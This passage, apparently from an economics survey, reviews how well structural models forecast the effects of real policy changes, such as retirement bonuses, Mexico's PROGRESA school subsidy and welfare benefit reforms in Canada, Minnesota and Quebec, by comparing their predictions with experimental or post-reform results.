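Both models predicted a large response, and the option value model was within 7 percentage points of the actual rate at every age from 59 to 62. With each age weighted equally, the option value model missed by about 14 points on average and the dynamic programming model by about 13. A forecast that repeated the 1981 rates would have missed by 23 points on average, but it would have been more accurate than both models at ages 55 to 57, where few people took the bonus, and at 65.

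The probits did much worse at predicting retirement under the bonus. The version with wages and pension rights fitted 1980, the year used for estimation, better than the option value model did, scoring 28 against 54 on the study's measure of mismatch across ages, where lower is better. Under the bonus, however, its score rose to 68 because it predicted far too many departures, while the option value model scored 38. A probit that included age also fitted 1980 well, but predicted almost no response to the bonus.

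Lumsdaine and colleagues attribute the overprediction to the probit's one-year horizon. A bonus of up to a year's salary is large compared with the gain from one more year of work, but much smaller compared with the gain from several. However, a longer horizon alone did not make the predictions accurate. The probit with the precalculated option value considered every future retirement date but still predicted very little response, probably because its assumed preferences gave free time no value, whereas the estimates of k in the other models mostly ranged from about 1.5 to 3.

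Choosing between the two forward-looking models is harder. Lumsdaine and colleagues judged the option value model slightly better at predicting the response to the bonus, but their own mismatch scores were better for dynamic programming, which scored between 24 and 34. The scores also cover only departure rates by age. As Schieber noted, an employer cares which workers leave, and a model can predict the right departure rate for 60-year-olds but be wrong about which of them leave.

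### Similar forecasts from different preferences

Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1994), in *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement*, repeated the test at another firm, again making the predictions after the event. This firm offered a bonus and better pensions to people who left in the first two months of 1983, and departure rates rose to three to five times the previous year's. Dynamic programming predicted the response better than the option value model did, although it had fitted the previous year's data less well.

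Describing the pension rules correctly also greatly improved the predictions. Some of the men had joined before 1951 and could retire on special terms. When the researchers ignored those terms, the model predicted far too many departures between ages 55 and 60. Including them cut the mismatch score under the bonus from 79 to 38 and barely changed the estimated preferences.

The researchers then used the first firm's dynamic programming estimates to predict departures among men at the second firm. These estimates predicted departures slightly less accurately than estimates from the second firm's own data, but the differences between the two sets of estimates were small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence that the preferences were not peculiar to one workplace.

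In a comment printed with the 1994 study, Rust pointed out a problem in the first study. Two versions of the dynamic programming model differed mainly in the assumed distribution of their random terms, and they predicted departures about equally well. In one, workers valued a dollar next year at 92 cents and k was about 3; in the other, the estimates were 62 cents and about 1.9. Rust found it "a bit disturbing" that such different estimates gave similar predictions, and expected the two versions to give different predictions for other policies.

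In their 1992 study, for example, Lumsdaine and colleagues simulated a rule under which nobody could claim Social Security before 65. The version with patient workers predicted that the retirement rate at 62 would fall from 24 to 21 percent, while the version with impatient workers predicted a fall from 27 to 18 percent. The bonus provided little evidence for choosing between them. Studies of Social Security often had to do without data on employers' pensions. When the researchers re-estimated the patient-worker version without data on the firm's pension, it predicted a fall from 29 to 8 percent.

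### Life expectancy and a Dutch reform

A later test in the Netherlands shows how much a forecast can depend on beliefs. In the 1990s, Dutch workers could retire from age 59 without a reduction in their pensions. In the early 2000s, the country began adjusting pensions based on the age at which people claimed them. De Bresser (2024), in *Evaluating the accuracy of counterfactuals*, estimated three models on data from the 1990s and compared their predictions with behavior from 2006 to 2016, after the reform.

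The models differed in how long they assumed people expected to live. One used official life tables, another used the average of what people said in surveys, and the last used each person's own answers. De Bresser reports these average retirement ages:

| | Before the reform | After the reform | Rise in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 61.2 | 63.8 | 2.6 |
| Life tables | 60.7 | 65.9 | 5.2 |
| Average survey answer | 60.9 | 65.1 | 4.2 |
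| Individual survey answers | 61.0 | 63.7 | 2.7 |

Before the reform, all three predictions were within half a year of the actual average, so a researcher in 2000 would have had little reason to prefer one model over the others. The new rules gave people who waited a larger pension for life, and the value of that increase depends on how long a person expects to live.

The close match deserves some caution because the actual rise of 2.6 years is a difference between two periods, and other influences on retirement may also have changed between them. The averages also include expected retirement ages for some people who were still working. Even so, the life-table forecast was twice the actual rise, a gap that would be hard to explain by measurement problems alone.

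Some studies use reforms to estimate a model rather than to test its forecasts. In *The Life-Cycle Effects of Pension Reforms*, Daminato and Padula estimated their model using a series of Italian reforms, so those reforms cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

### A forecast made before the reform

In a rarer case, involving the United States military, researchers published a forecast before anyone could respond to the policy. Under the military's old system, members who left before 20 years of service received no pension, and only about 19 percent of active-duty members stayed that long. The Blended Retirement System, which began in 2018, cut the pension for a full career by a fifth and added government contributions to a savings account that members could keep if they left early. New recruits joined the new system automatically. Members with fewer than 12 years of service had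 until the end of 2018 to switch.

RAND used its dynamic retention model, a dynamic programming model of decisions to stay in the military or leave, to forecast how many service members would switch to the blended retirement plan. According to Stars and Stripes' *Almost a million current military personnel are expected to opt for blended*, the 2016 forecast was 916,754 people, about half of those eligible. The military's actuaries reluctantly adopted the forecast because they had no better basis. *'Blended' Military Retirement Plan Not as Popular as Projected* (2019) reports that they assumed 95 percent of enlisted members with one year of service would switch. This was a reasonable guess if members chose based on money, since most of this group would never qualify for the old pension.

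The final counts in Philpott's *Final Opt-in Rates for Blended Retirement Yield More Surprises* add up to about 403,000 people who switched, or 44 percent of the forecast. Philpott puts the result lower, at a third of the forecast. The model missed by 514,000 people, while a forecast that nobody would switch would have missed by 403,000.

Part of the explanation resembles the BART case. Switching pension plans was a new option, and the retention model came from data on people who stayed or left, which contained nothing about their willingness to switch. RAND's economists told Philpott that they had lacked such data. The model had a good record of predicting how many people would stay in return for a bonus, but that is a different decision from whether to switch plans.

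Switching rates also varied greatly between services. Among active-duty members, 59 percent of eligible Marines switched, compared with 33 percent in the Navy, 29 percent in the Air Force and 26 percent in the Army. Only the Marine Corps required everyone to choose a plan. In the other services, members who did nothing stayed in the old one. This suggests that inertia kept many people from switching, though the Pentagon's compensation director gave more credit to the Marines' hands-on leadership. Lack of training does not explain the gap, because the Department of Defense's *Assessing Implementation of the Blended Retirement System* (2024) reports that 99 percent of eligible Army members completed the course on the choice, compared with 94 percent of Marines.

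RAND's *The Blended Retirement System* also predicted that the new system could keep as many people in the military as the old one if the services set mid-career bonuses at the right level. This prediction can't be fully tested until at least 2038, when the first recruits enrolled automatically in the new system can complete 20 years of service. The Department of Defense's *BRS Symposium Executive Summary Placemat* warns that current projections rely partly on people who chose to switch, who may not resemble those recruits.

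### Retirement norms, mistaken beliefs and early reactions

Inertia can explain why people fail to switch plans, but not why so many retire at 65. In 1980, 85 percent of the 65-year-olds at the first firm left. The forward-looking models predicted about a third, even though they were fitted to that year's data. Lumsdaine and colleagues called this an "age-65 retirement effect" and found nothing in earnings or benefits that explained it.

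Medicare, the public health insurance that Americans receive at 65, could explain why the model predicted too few departures at that age. In their 1994 study, Lumsdaine and colleagues added the cost of medical insurance to wages and benefits, but the predicted departure rate at 65 fell from 28 to 22 percent, further from the actual 64 percent. The firm already gave its retirees free health insurance, so Medicare may matter more elsewhere, and workers may not value insurance at its cost. Still, the result leaves open the possibility that people retire at 65 because of a social norm.

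A researcher can make any model fit retirements at 65 by adding a constant for leaving at that age. If a government then raises the normal pension age to 67, the researcher must decide whether to move the constant. It should stay at 65 if it reflects a fixed habit, but move to 67 if people follow the official age. The two assumptions could give very different forecasts, and which is right cannot be determined from data collected before the change.

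Estimates of people's preferences can also be wrong because people misunderstand the pension rules. Blesch and Veltri (2025), in *Life-Cycle Responses to Pension Reform*, found in survey data that people strongly overestimate the penalty for retiring early and are unsure how the official retirement age will change. In a model that uses the true rules, someone who keeps working because they overestimate the penalty appears to care little for free time. The model may then fit current behavior well but still wrongly predict what would happen if the government changed the penalty or explained it better.

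People may also respond before a reform takes effect. Bi and Zubairy (2021) studied pension changes in ten wealthy countries and found that when governments cut pensions immediately, people close to retirement worked longer. When governments announced cuts for later years, they tended to leave work sooner, especially where people trusted the government less. A model that treats the reform as a surprise would not predict those departures. If its estimation data include the years between the announcement and the cut, it would also wrongly attribute the response to the reform to a preference for retiring early.

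## Predicting school attendance under Mexico's PROGRESA subsidy

Mexico's PROGRESA program, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. For the evaluation, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start almost two years before the other 186. The later villages gave researchers a comparison group for testing forecasts. A pension reform usually doesn't provide one, because it reaches everyone in a firm or country at once.

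The payments rose with each grade, because older children can earn more by working. In late 1998 a family received 70 pesos a month for a child in third grade and 135 for one in sixth. The payment jumped to 200 pesos for boys and 210 for girls in seventh grade, the first year of junior secondary school, and reached 225 for boys and 255 for girls in ninth. Girls received more because fewer of them continued past primary school. To qualify, children had to attend at least 85 percent of school days. Together with a smaller health and nutrition grant, the payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income.

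Before the program, nearly all children attended school until age 11, but only 48 percent of boys and 40 percent of girls attended at 15. According to Todd and Wolpin's 2023 survey, attendance after a year was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the villages with payments, depending on age and sex.

### Using children's wages to predict a subsidy's effect

Public schools charged no tuition, so past data contained no variation in the price of attendance. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) instead used differences in the wages children could earn, which families give up when they send a child to school. The study later appeared in a journal as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), but the estimates below come from the 2003 version.

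A simplified version of the model has one child, who either attends school or works for a wage w. Families value a child's attendance at α pesos on average, and their individual values vary around α in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the government pays b pesos for attendance, the share of families who choose school is

P(school) = Φ[(α + b − w) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the retirement probits. Suppose α is 500 pesos a month, σ is 400 and the wage is 500. Half of the families then choose school without a subsidy. A payment of 200 pesos has the same effect as cutting the wage to 300, and raises the share to 69 percent. If wages differ across families, a researcher can estimate α and σ from data in which b is zero for everyone.

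As in the welfare example, the surveys recorded wages only for those who worked, and only about 8 percent of children aged 12 to 15 did. Todd and Wolpin therefore had to estimate what the others could have earned. They estimated that the average wage offer was about a third of working children's average wage.

Estimating the model also required a variable that affects children's wages but not how much families value schooling. The estimation used the distance from the village to the nearest city, since children near cities can earn more. The estimates could be wrong if parents near cities also value schooling differently, for example because educated adults find better jobs there.

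### The full model of family decisions

In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to try for another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, do paid work. The couple values consumption, the number of children they have, their children's schooling, and the help of children who stay at home. There is a cost to attending junior secondary school, which rises with the distance to the school, and a separate cost to sending a child who has fallen behind. Children who attend school may fail the grade.

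The family can't save or borrow, so its consumption each year equals its income:

C = y + Σ wₙhₙ + Σ bₙsₙ

Here y is the parents' income, and wₙ and bₙ are the wage and school payment available to child n. hₙ is 1 if the child works, sₙ is 1 if the child attends school, and each is 0 otherwise. Without the program, every bₙ is zero. Todd and Wolpin forecast the program's effects by setting each bₙ to the actual payment and solving the couple's problem again.

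Todd and Wolpin solved the model backward from the year the wife turns 59, as in other dynamic discrete choice models. The calculation is large because a couple with three children aged 12 to 15 has 54 possible combinations of choices in a single year, and each combination affects the choices available later. To reduce it, they ruled out some unusual combinations, calculated future values for a sample of possible situations, and used a fitted formula for the rest. They also allowed for three types of family with different tastes and earning power.

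They estimated the model on landless families so they didn't have to model farm work. The data covered 1,362 households in the control villages and 1,949 in the treatment villages, but for the treatment villages they used only the year before payments began. They then predicted attendance in the treatment villages during the first year of payments.

This test assumes that the control families did not expect to join the program later. If they had, some might have kept children in school in 1998 in the hope of future payments. Todd and Wolpin found that the model fitted the 1998 data about as well as the 1997 data, from before any family could have known of the program, and concluded that there was no strong evidence that the control families had expected to join.

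### Predicted and measured attendance

The table compares the forecasts for eligible families with what happened. "Behind" means that a child had completed fewer grades than is normal for their age. The measured effect is the difference in attendance between treatment and control villages in 1998. The paper marks which effects are statistically significant but gives no standard errors, so those in parentheses are calculated from its attendance rates and group sizes. They are probably too small, because the calculation treats children as independent although the government assigned whole villages to treatment or control.

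Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effect for three groups that had not received the payments. For each group, they used the model to predict attendance with the payments, then subtracted actual attendance. The last column gives the range across the three groups.

| Group | Predicted attendance with payments, % | Actual attendance with payments, % | Measured effect, points (standard error) | Predicted effect, points |
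|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 7.9 (4.6) | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Girls 12–15, behind | 72.3 | 71.4 | 12.7 (5.7) | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 58.7 | 51.5 | 7.1 (8.5) | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 12–15 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 3.8 (4.2) | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Boys 12–15, behind | 72.9 | 71.6 | 4.2 (5.2) | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished primary school | 66.7 | 58.3 | 1.2 (8.3) | 13.7 to 19.0 |

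For children aged 12 to 15 as a group, predicted attendance was within a percentage point of actual attendance. The predictions were less accurate for 14- and 15-year-olds. The model predicted 51 percent attendance for girls and 66 percent for boys, while the actual rates were 57 and 61 percent. Almost all children aged 6 to 11 attended with or without the payments, so the forecasts for them were accurate but a weak test of the model.

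The model predicted attendance under the subsidy more accurately than it predicted the subsidy's effect. In the control villages in 1998, it predicted attendance of 61.8 percent for girls and 68.8 percent for boys, but the actual rates were 66.5 and 72.5 percent. Subtracting these forecasts from those for the treatment villages gives predicted effects of 13.1 percentage points for girls and 8.3 for boys, compared with measured effects of 7.9 and 3.8. The model underpredicted attendance without the subsidy and overpredicted the subsidy's effect, and these errors largely canceled out in the forecasts for the treatment villages.

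Each of those predictions is only a little more than one standard error from the measured effect, so chance could explain the gap. But the test was easy to pass, because the result for girls is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 17 points.

The model predicted the subsidy's effect on girls' attendance better than a forecast of no effect would have. For boys, that forecast would have missed by 3.8 points, and the model's predictions missed by 3.9 to 7 points. However, boys' attendance in the treatment villages rose by 6.8 points from the year before, which is closer to the model's predictions. In the full experiment, which also included families with land, boys responded about as much as girls, as the model had predicted. The small effect measured for landless boys may therefore be partly due to chance.

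The model's predictions were least accurate for teenagers who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. It overpredicted attendance by 7 percentage points for girls and 8 for boys. These measurements are imprecise because the treatment villages had fewer than 100 such children of each sex, but the errors were in the same direction for both. These teenagers were also close to deciding whether to continue into junior secondary school, the decision the program most needed to change.

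The model also predicted that families exposed to the program throughout their marriage would have 4.28 children on average, compared with 4.24 without it. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, state that the program had no effect on fertility. This agrees with the forecast, but the experiment was too short to show how many children families would eventually have.

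### Whether families value a grant like a wage

In Todd and Wolpin's budget equation, a peso from the program is worth the same as a peso that a child earns. Attanasio and colleagues questioned this. A family receives the grant only when the child is in school and the wage only when the child is not, and money may matter more in one case than in the other. For instance, a family may need more cash when its child is in school, to buy shoes and books. Equal changes in the grant and in the wage would then affect attendance by different amounts.

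Data from the control villages can't show whether the grant and the wage have the same effect on attendance, because nobody there received a grant. Attanasio and colleagues therefore estimated their model on both the treatment and control villages and let the two effects differ, which left no holdout group for testing the model's predictions. Their model is simpler in other ways, since it treats each child separately, leaves out fertility, and includes only school and work as options, though it follows children to age 17.

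Wolpin replied in 2013 that Attanasio and colleagues had not needed both arms of the experiment. According to Todd and Wolpin's survey, he argued that Attanasio and colleagues did not write out the family's whole decision problem, including its budget, so their model implies the same behavior as one in which the program affects families only through the money. Todd and Wolpin add that PROGRESA differs from the welfare example with stigma, because every eligible family whose child attended school received the payment.

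This reply is about which data the model required, and it doesn't establish that families treat grants and wages alike. The holdout test offers some evidence on that, because the forecast for girls would probably have been further off if their families had valued a grant at half or twice its amount in wages. But given the standard errors, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Attanasio and colleagues also found that the program raised children's wages in the treatment villages, because fewer children were available for work. Higher wages weaken the program's effect by making it more attractive to leave school. Todd and Wolpin assumed in their forecast that wages would not change. When they simulated a 25 percent rise in children's wages as an illustration, the program's long-run effect on schooling shrank by 15 percent for girls and 31 percent for boys.

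A simpler model than either of these may be enough to forecast attendance. In *How do ex ante simulations compare with ex post evaluations*, Leite, Narayan and Skoufias predicted the effects of programs in Mexico and Ecuador with a static model, in which families do not plan for later years. They estimated it using surveys of eligible families in the treatment areas from before the payments began, and report that some of the predicted effects matched the experimental results well. A static model is less useful for predicting how much schooling children will eventually complete, because that depends on decisions made over many years.

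### A failed forecast of spending on food

A standard demand model failed badly at predicting how payments from the same program would change what families bought. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) tested the model in *The Demand for Food of Poor Urban Mexican Households*, using the program's expansion to cities, which began in 2002 under the name Oportunidades.

The model was an Engel curve, which relates the share of spending that goes to food to the family's total spending:

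food share = a + b · log(total spending)

Poor families spend a larger share of their budget on food than richer ones, so b is normally negative. With a b of −0.1, for example, a family that spends 66 percent of its budget on food would spend about 64 percent on food if its total spending rose by a fifth. Angelucci and Attanasio estimated the curve on families not yet receiving payments, then applied it to the program's measured effect on total spending, so they didn't have to forecast how much of the payments families would spend.

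The curve predicted that the food share would fall, but the share rose. The model also greatly underestimated the increase in the share spent on meat, fish, eggs and dairy products. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rural experiment because officials chose the poorest areas first and evaluators matched them with similar city blocks that joined later. But the same failure occurred in Colombia. *Food and Cash Transfers* (Attanasio, Battistin and Mesnard, 2011) found that a 10 percent rise in spending among poor families there should lower the food share by 1 percent, yet a similar program raised it.

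Angelucci and Attanasio's explanation is that the payments went to mothers. The standard model treats a household as one person with one set of tastes. Suppose instead that the household maximizes a weighted average of the woman's and the man's utility:

U = μ · U(woman) + (1 − μ) · U(man)

If μ rises with the woman's share of the income, and women care more about food, paying her changes what the household buys even if neither person's tastes change. A curve estimated before the program would reflect the old μ and give the wrong forecast. Angelucci and Attanasio estimated the curves again in 2004 and found that they had changed only in the areas with payments, which is consistent with this explanation.

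The program also required mothers to attend classes on health and nutrition, which might have changed their tastes directly. To separate the two explanations, Angelucci and Attanasio looked at households headed by a single woman who already earned most of the income. These women also had to attend the classes, but the payments could hardly increase their control over the budget. Their curves did not change, which favors the bargaining explanation. This evidence is indirect, because single mothers may differ from married ones in how much they learned from the classes or already knew.

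Todd and Wolpin's schooling model also treats the couple as a single decision maker. If paying the subsidy to mothers had led households to give education much more weight, attendance should have risen by more than the model predicted. It rose by less for most groups, so any such effect was probably small or offset by other errors. Treating the couple as a single decision maker can therefore be adequate for predicting some decisions but not others, even within the same program.

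### Moving money from early to later grades

After testing their model, Todd and Wolpin used it to look for a better payment schedule. Nearly all children complete fifth grade, so payments for grades three to five mostly go to families whose children would have attended school without them. In their simulation, ending those payments cut the program's cost from about 26,100 to 15,700 pesos per family.

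It would also reduce the program's gain in schooling by about 30 percent, because older brothers and sisters would get less schooling. A payment for a child in fourth grade raises the family's income, which makes it easier to keep a teenager in school. In the simulations, the loss was zero in families with one child and about 35 percent in families with five or more.

Todd and Wolpin then simulated using the savings to raise payments for grades six to nine by 43 percent. The table shows the results for children whose families had access to the program from the time of marriage.

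| | No program | Original payments | Payments moved to grades 6–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years of schooling, girls | 6.29 | 6.83 | 6.97 |
| Average years of schooling, boys | 6.42 | 6.96 | 7.07 |
| Girls completing ninth grade, % | 19.2 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Boys completing ninth grade, % | 22.8 | 28.0 | 31.8 |
| Cost per family, pesos | 0 | 26,096 | 25,193 |

The redesign would increase the program's effect on average schooling by about a quarter at slightly lower cost. But it would take money from families whose children leave school early, and these families are likely to be among the poorest. Slightly fewer children would also complete sixth grade.

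Attanasio and colleagues' model supports the same change. Todd and Wolpin report in their survey that the change would raise attendance at ages 15 and 16 by as much as 100 percent, though presumably they mean the program's effect on attendance would rise by that much, not attendance itself. The agreement is encouraging because the models differ so much, but both rely on data from the same villages.

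The experiment could not test the redesign because Mexican law did not allow the government to offer eligible families different payment schedules. The forecast therefore relies on the model to predict how teenagers would respond to payments larger than anyone had received. The redesign would give more money to some of the teenagers whose attendance Todd and Wolpin's model had most overpredicted, so the real gain could be smaller than the simulated one.

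Where the survey discusses the redesign, it cites no later reform that tried it. Such a reform would test the predictions that higher payments keep more teenagers in school and that younger children still attend when their families are no longer paid for it.

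## Predicting work and welfare use after benefit and tax reforms

Mexico's program paid families to send children to school, so the direction of its effect was never much in doubt. A change in welfare benefits can move people into work or out of it. Most programs pay a maximum benefit G to people with no earnings and reduce it by a share t of whatever they earn:

benefit = G − t · earnings

Suppose a mother with no earnings receives a benefit G of $600 a month, which falls by t dollars for each dollar she earns. At t = 1, a mother who earns $400 loses $400 in benefits, so working doesn't raise her income. If the government lowers t to 0.5, she keeps $200 of her earnings and has more reason to take the job. But the benefit now runs out at earnings of $1,200 instead of $600, so a mother who earns $1,000 becomes eligible for $100 and may decide to work fewer hours. To forecast total hours of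 work, a researcher needs to know how many women are in each position and how strongly they respond.

### Early tests with rent subsidies and income guarantees

Todd and Wolpin describe how David Wise used the control group of a rent-subsidy experiment to forecast its results in 1985, but they don't say how accurate the forecast was. As far as they know, nobody tried this again with a randomized experiment until their own study of PROGRESA two decades later.

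A more recent housing test used Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that randomly assigned poor families to three groups. One group received help finding a home and rent vouchers that, for the first year, could be used only in neighborhoods with less than 10 percent poverty. Another received vouchers valid anywhere, and the third received no voucher. Todd and Wolpin report that Galiani, Murphy and Pantano estimated a model of neighborhood choice on 369 Boston households that had either the restricted voucher or none, and that the model successfully predicted where the 172 households with unrestricted vouchers would move. This was an easier test than Wise's because the estimation data already showed how some families responded to a voucher.

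In the best-known early comparisons for work, researchers set the responses implied by labor supply models, estimated from ordinary survey data, against those measured in the negative income tax experiments of the 1970s. These experiments guaranteed poor families an income and reduced the payment as they earned more. Gary Burtless summarized many of the comparisons in 1987. Hours of work were somewhat more responsive to the tax rate in the models than in the experiments.

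Todd and Wolpin add that the experiments had design problems, so researchers did not assume the experimental estimates were better. They know of no study that used these experiments for a holdout test. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, recalls that 1980s surveys reported some "absurd" estimates of how taxes and wages affect work, and that such results also helped drive many economists away from structural models.

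### A temporary earnings supplement in Canada

In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project offered an earnings supplement to randomly chosen single parents who had been on welfare for about a year. To receive it, they had to leave welfare for a full-time job within 12 months. For up to three years, the supplement then paid half the gap between their earnings and a benchmark of $37,000 a year in British Columbia or $30,000 in New Brunswick. A New Brunswick mother who earned $14,000 a year would have received another $8,000.

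In a test included in Todd and Wolpin's survey, Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith used a standard model of job search. They set its parameters separately for each province, using the control group and outside data, and predicted how quickly mothers offered the supplement would leave welfare for work.

In the model, a mother on welfare chooses how much effort p to put into finding a job. Effort costs her c · p^z, and her chance of finding a job is m · p. If a job would make her better off by D, her best choice is the level of effort at which a little more would cost as much as it is expected to gain:

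c · z · p^(z−1) = m · D

Effort is therefore proportional to D^(1/(z−1)). The supplement raises D, and z determines how much harder she searches as a result. Lise and his colleagues took z = 1.85 from a study of Danish data. At that value, doubling D multiplies effort by 2.3, compared with only 1.4 at z = 3.

The control group provides no information about z, because for any value of z, some value of c reproduces the rate at which control mothers found jobs. The same problem arises with stigma in the welfare example.

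The forecast was close in British Columbia, where the predicted effect on the share of mothers still on welfare did not differ significantly from the measured effect over four and a half years. In New Brunswick, the model predicted far too many moves into work, and its predicted effect was more than two and a half times the measured one.

The researchers then recalibrated the model, choosing the z that best matched the experimental results. The best value for British Columbia was close to the Danish one. It was much higher for New Brunswick, which means mothers there increased their search effort less than the original model assumed. The model fits New Brunswick much better with the new value, but it is now calibrated to the data that had been available for testing it.

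The model's success in British Columbia therefore depended on a borrowed value that happened to suit that province. With z = 1.5, the model would have matched the control group's welfare use after 3 and 4.5 years but mispredicted the supplement's effect. A researcher with data only from British Columbia would also have had no warning that the model would fail in New Brunswick.

A second experiment, in the Vancouver area, provides better evidence for the British Columbia version. Randomly chosen new welfare recipients learned that they could qualify for the supplement if they stayed on welfare for a year, which gave them a reason to delay leaving. The share still on welfare after 12 months rose by 3.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. The model predicted a rise of 4.3 points, so it correctly forecast a response to the same supplement opposite to that in the first experiment.

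Both experiments were too small to affect the wider labor market. When Lise and his colleagues simulated a province-wide program, it displaced other job seekers and changed wages, which reversed the conclusion of the cost-benefit analysis. The experiments cannot test these predicted effects.

### Minnesota and Vermont: good fit, poor forecasts

Choi (2012), in *Evaluating a Structural Model of Labor Supply and Welfare Participation*, tested a type of model that economists often use to simulate welfare and tax reforms, using data from randomized experiments in Minnesota and Vermont in the mid-1990s. Under the existing program, most recipients lost a dollar of benefits for each dollar they earned above a small allowance. The new programs reduced benefits by 62 cents per dollar in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont. Choi excluded participants who also faced work requirements to isolate the financial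 incentives.

In Choi's static model, each woman chooses among nine levels of weekly hours, from 0 to 80, and decides whether to claim welfare if she is eligible. Her utility is

U = β₁C + β₂H + β₃C² + β₄H² + β₅CH − φP

where C is her income after taxes and benefits, H is her hours of work, P is 1 if she claims and 0 otherwise, and φ is the stigma or trouble of claiming. Adding a random term to each option gives the logit formula. Choi estimated six versions on 753 single mothers in Minnesota's control group. Three included a fixed cost of working, such as commuting or childcare, and four let tastes for work and welfare vary in ways the data did not record.

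The versions with a fixed cost almost perfectly reproduced the shares of women in the control group in each combination of hours and welfare use, and their errors in average hours, welfare use and income were below 2 percent. The versions without a fixed cost predicted too many part-time workers.

The forecasts were poor. The table compares them with the effects measured about three years after the women joined the Minnesota experiment and three and a half years after they joined Vermont's. The last column gives a simple calculation by Choi, which assumes that nobody changes their working hours and that every woman who becomes eligible under the new rules claims benefits.

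| | Measured effect | Choi's six versions | No change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, welfare use | +22.6 points | +4.8 to +12.5 points in five; no increase in one | +24.3 points |
| Minnesota, hours of work | −10% | Almost no change, or an increase | No change |
| Vermont, welfare use | No significant change | Increase in five of six | +8.7 points |

All six versions predicted either no increase in welfare use in Minnesota or much too small a one. The simple calculation was within 2 points, even though it contains no estimated preferences. It did worse in Vermont, where a forecast of no change would have been most accurate. Minnesota's program raised net government costs by half, but four versions underpredicted the increase by 31 to 93 percent and the other two predicted no increase.

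Good fit did not help identify the better forecasts. The versions with a fixed cost predicted the programs' effects no more accurately than the others, and sometimes less accurately. The one version that predicted Vermont's overall results well was also the one that missed the rise in welfare use in Minnesota, so it may have predicted too little response everywhere.

In the simpler forms of the model, the estimated fixed cost of working was about $700 a week, nearly twice the working women's average earnings. This was a warning sign, because commuting does not cost that much. The parameter was probably capturing something else that made part-time work rare, such as a shortage of part-time jobs, which might not respond to a benefit reform in the way a real cost would.

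The control group also provided little evidence about the women whose behavior mattered most. Under the old rules, most women with full-time jobs earned too much to claim benefits, so the model's estimate of their willingness to claim was based on women who worked less. That estimate may have overstated their reluctance. Women in the new program could also keep their benefits when they found a job, which may be easier than applying for benefits while working, but a static model treats the two as the same.

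Hansen and Liu (2012), in *Estimating Labor Supply Responses and Welfare Participation*, offer another explanation, which is that Choi's model ignored childcare costs and was too restrictive about how tastes could differ. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the model's fixed cost is meant to include childcare, though it did not vary with the number of children. The second is also open to question, because the simplest version of the model predicted the largest rise in welfare use and came closest to the actual rise, while the version with the most flexible tastes and a fixed cost predicted a rise of only 4.8 points. A different way of modeling tastes might still have worked better.

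The Minnesota benchmark is itself flawed because the treatment group contained, by design, relatively few new welfare applicants, and the 2012 analysis did not adjust for this. If new applicants tend to leave welfare sooner, the true effect on welfare use was smaller than 22.6 points. But the two groups were similar in most other recorded ways, so the shortage of new applicants is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

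### Higher benefits for young men in Quebec

Hansen and Liu reached a much more favorable conclusion about a similar static model. Until 1989, Quebec paid $185 a month in welfare to single people under 30 and far more to people aged 30 or over. The province then raised the younger group's benefit to $507. Hansen and Liu estimated their model on 1986 census data for 1,034 single men aged 20 to 39 with no education beyond high school, and used it to predict the effect of the increase.

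Their benchmark was a regression discontinuity estimate, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Men of 29 and 31 should be alike in most ways, so a sudden drop in employment at 30 would probably be due to the higher benefit. The table shows the benchmark and the predictions of six versions of the model, in percentage points. "Types" are groups of men with different unrecorded tastes.

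| Version | Change in employment | Change in welfare use |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed cost of working | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Fixed cost | −9.0 | +10.0 |
| Fixed cost, two types | −7.5 | +7.2 |
| Fixed cost, three types | −5.1 | +4.7 |
| Fixed cost, four types (preferred) | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| Fixed cost, five types | −3.9 | +3.8 |
| Benchmark (standard error) | −4.1 (7.3) | +1.3 (6.1) |

The preferred four-type version's employment forecast is very close to the benchmark, but the benchmark's margin of error is about 14 points either way. It is therefore compatible with every forecast in the table, including almost no effect and a fall of 9 points. Hansen and Liu also used closeness to the benchmark as one of their criteria for choosing among the versions, though they might have chosen this one anyway because it also fitted the hours data best.

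Thomas Lemieux and Kevin Milligan provided a more precise benchmark in 2008, using fuller census records. They estimated that the higher benefit reduced employment among men who had not finished high school by 3.8 to 5.6 points and raised their welfare use by 3.3 to 4.1 points. Hansen and Liu's predictions for the same group were close to these estimates, with a 5.0-point fall in employment and a 4.5-point rise in welfare use.

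However, the estimation sample included men over 30, who already received the higher benefit, so this was not a forecast of behavior under a benefit level missing from the data. Todd and Wolpin describe the benchmark as coming from after the reform, but by then benefits no longer differed at age 30. In the 2012 version of their paper, Hansen and Liu calculated the benchmark from their own pre-reform sample. The comparison therefore shows that two methods give similar results when applied to the same difference between younger and older men.

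Hansen and Liu also applied their model to men in the later 1991 census, using the 1990 tax and benefit rules, and predicted that 19.0 percent would be out of work. The actual figure was 16.1 percent, down from 21.5 percent in the earlier sample, so the model did better than a forecast of no change. It also overpredicted the share working between 2,000 and 2,500 hours a year, at 37.1 percent against an actual 32.1 percent. The economy and the mix of men in the sample had changed too, so this test is less informative about the benefit reform itself.

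### Holding out a state with much lower benefits

Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, deliberately chose holdout data that differed from the estimation data in the policy whose effects they wanted to forecast. They estimated a dynamic model of women's decisions about work, children and welfare on data from American states that paid much higher welfare benefits than Texas, then used it to predict the behavior of women in Texas.

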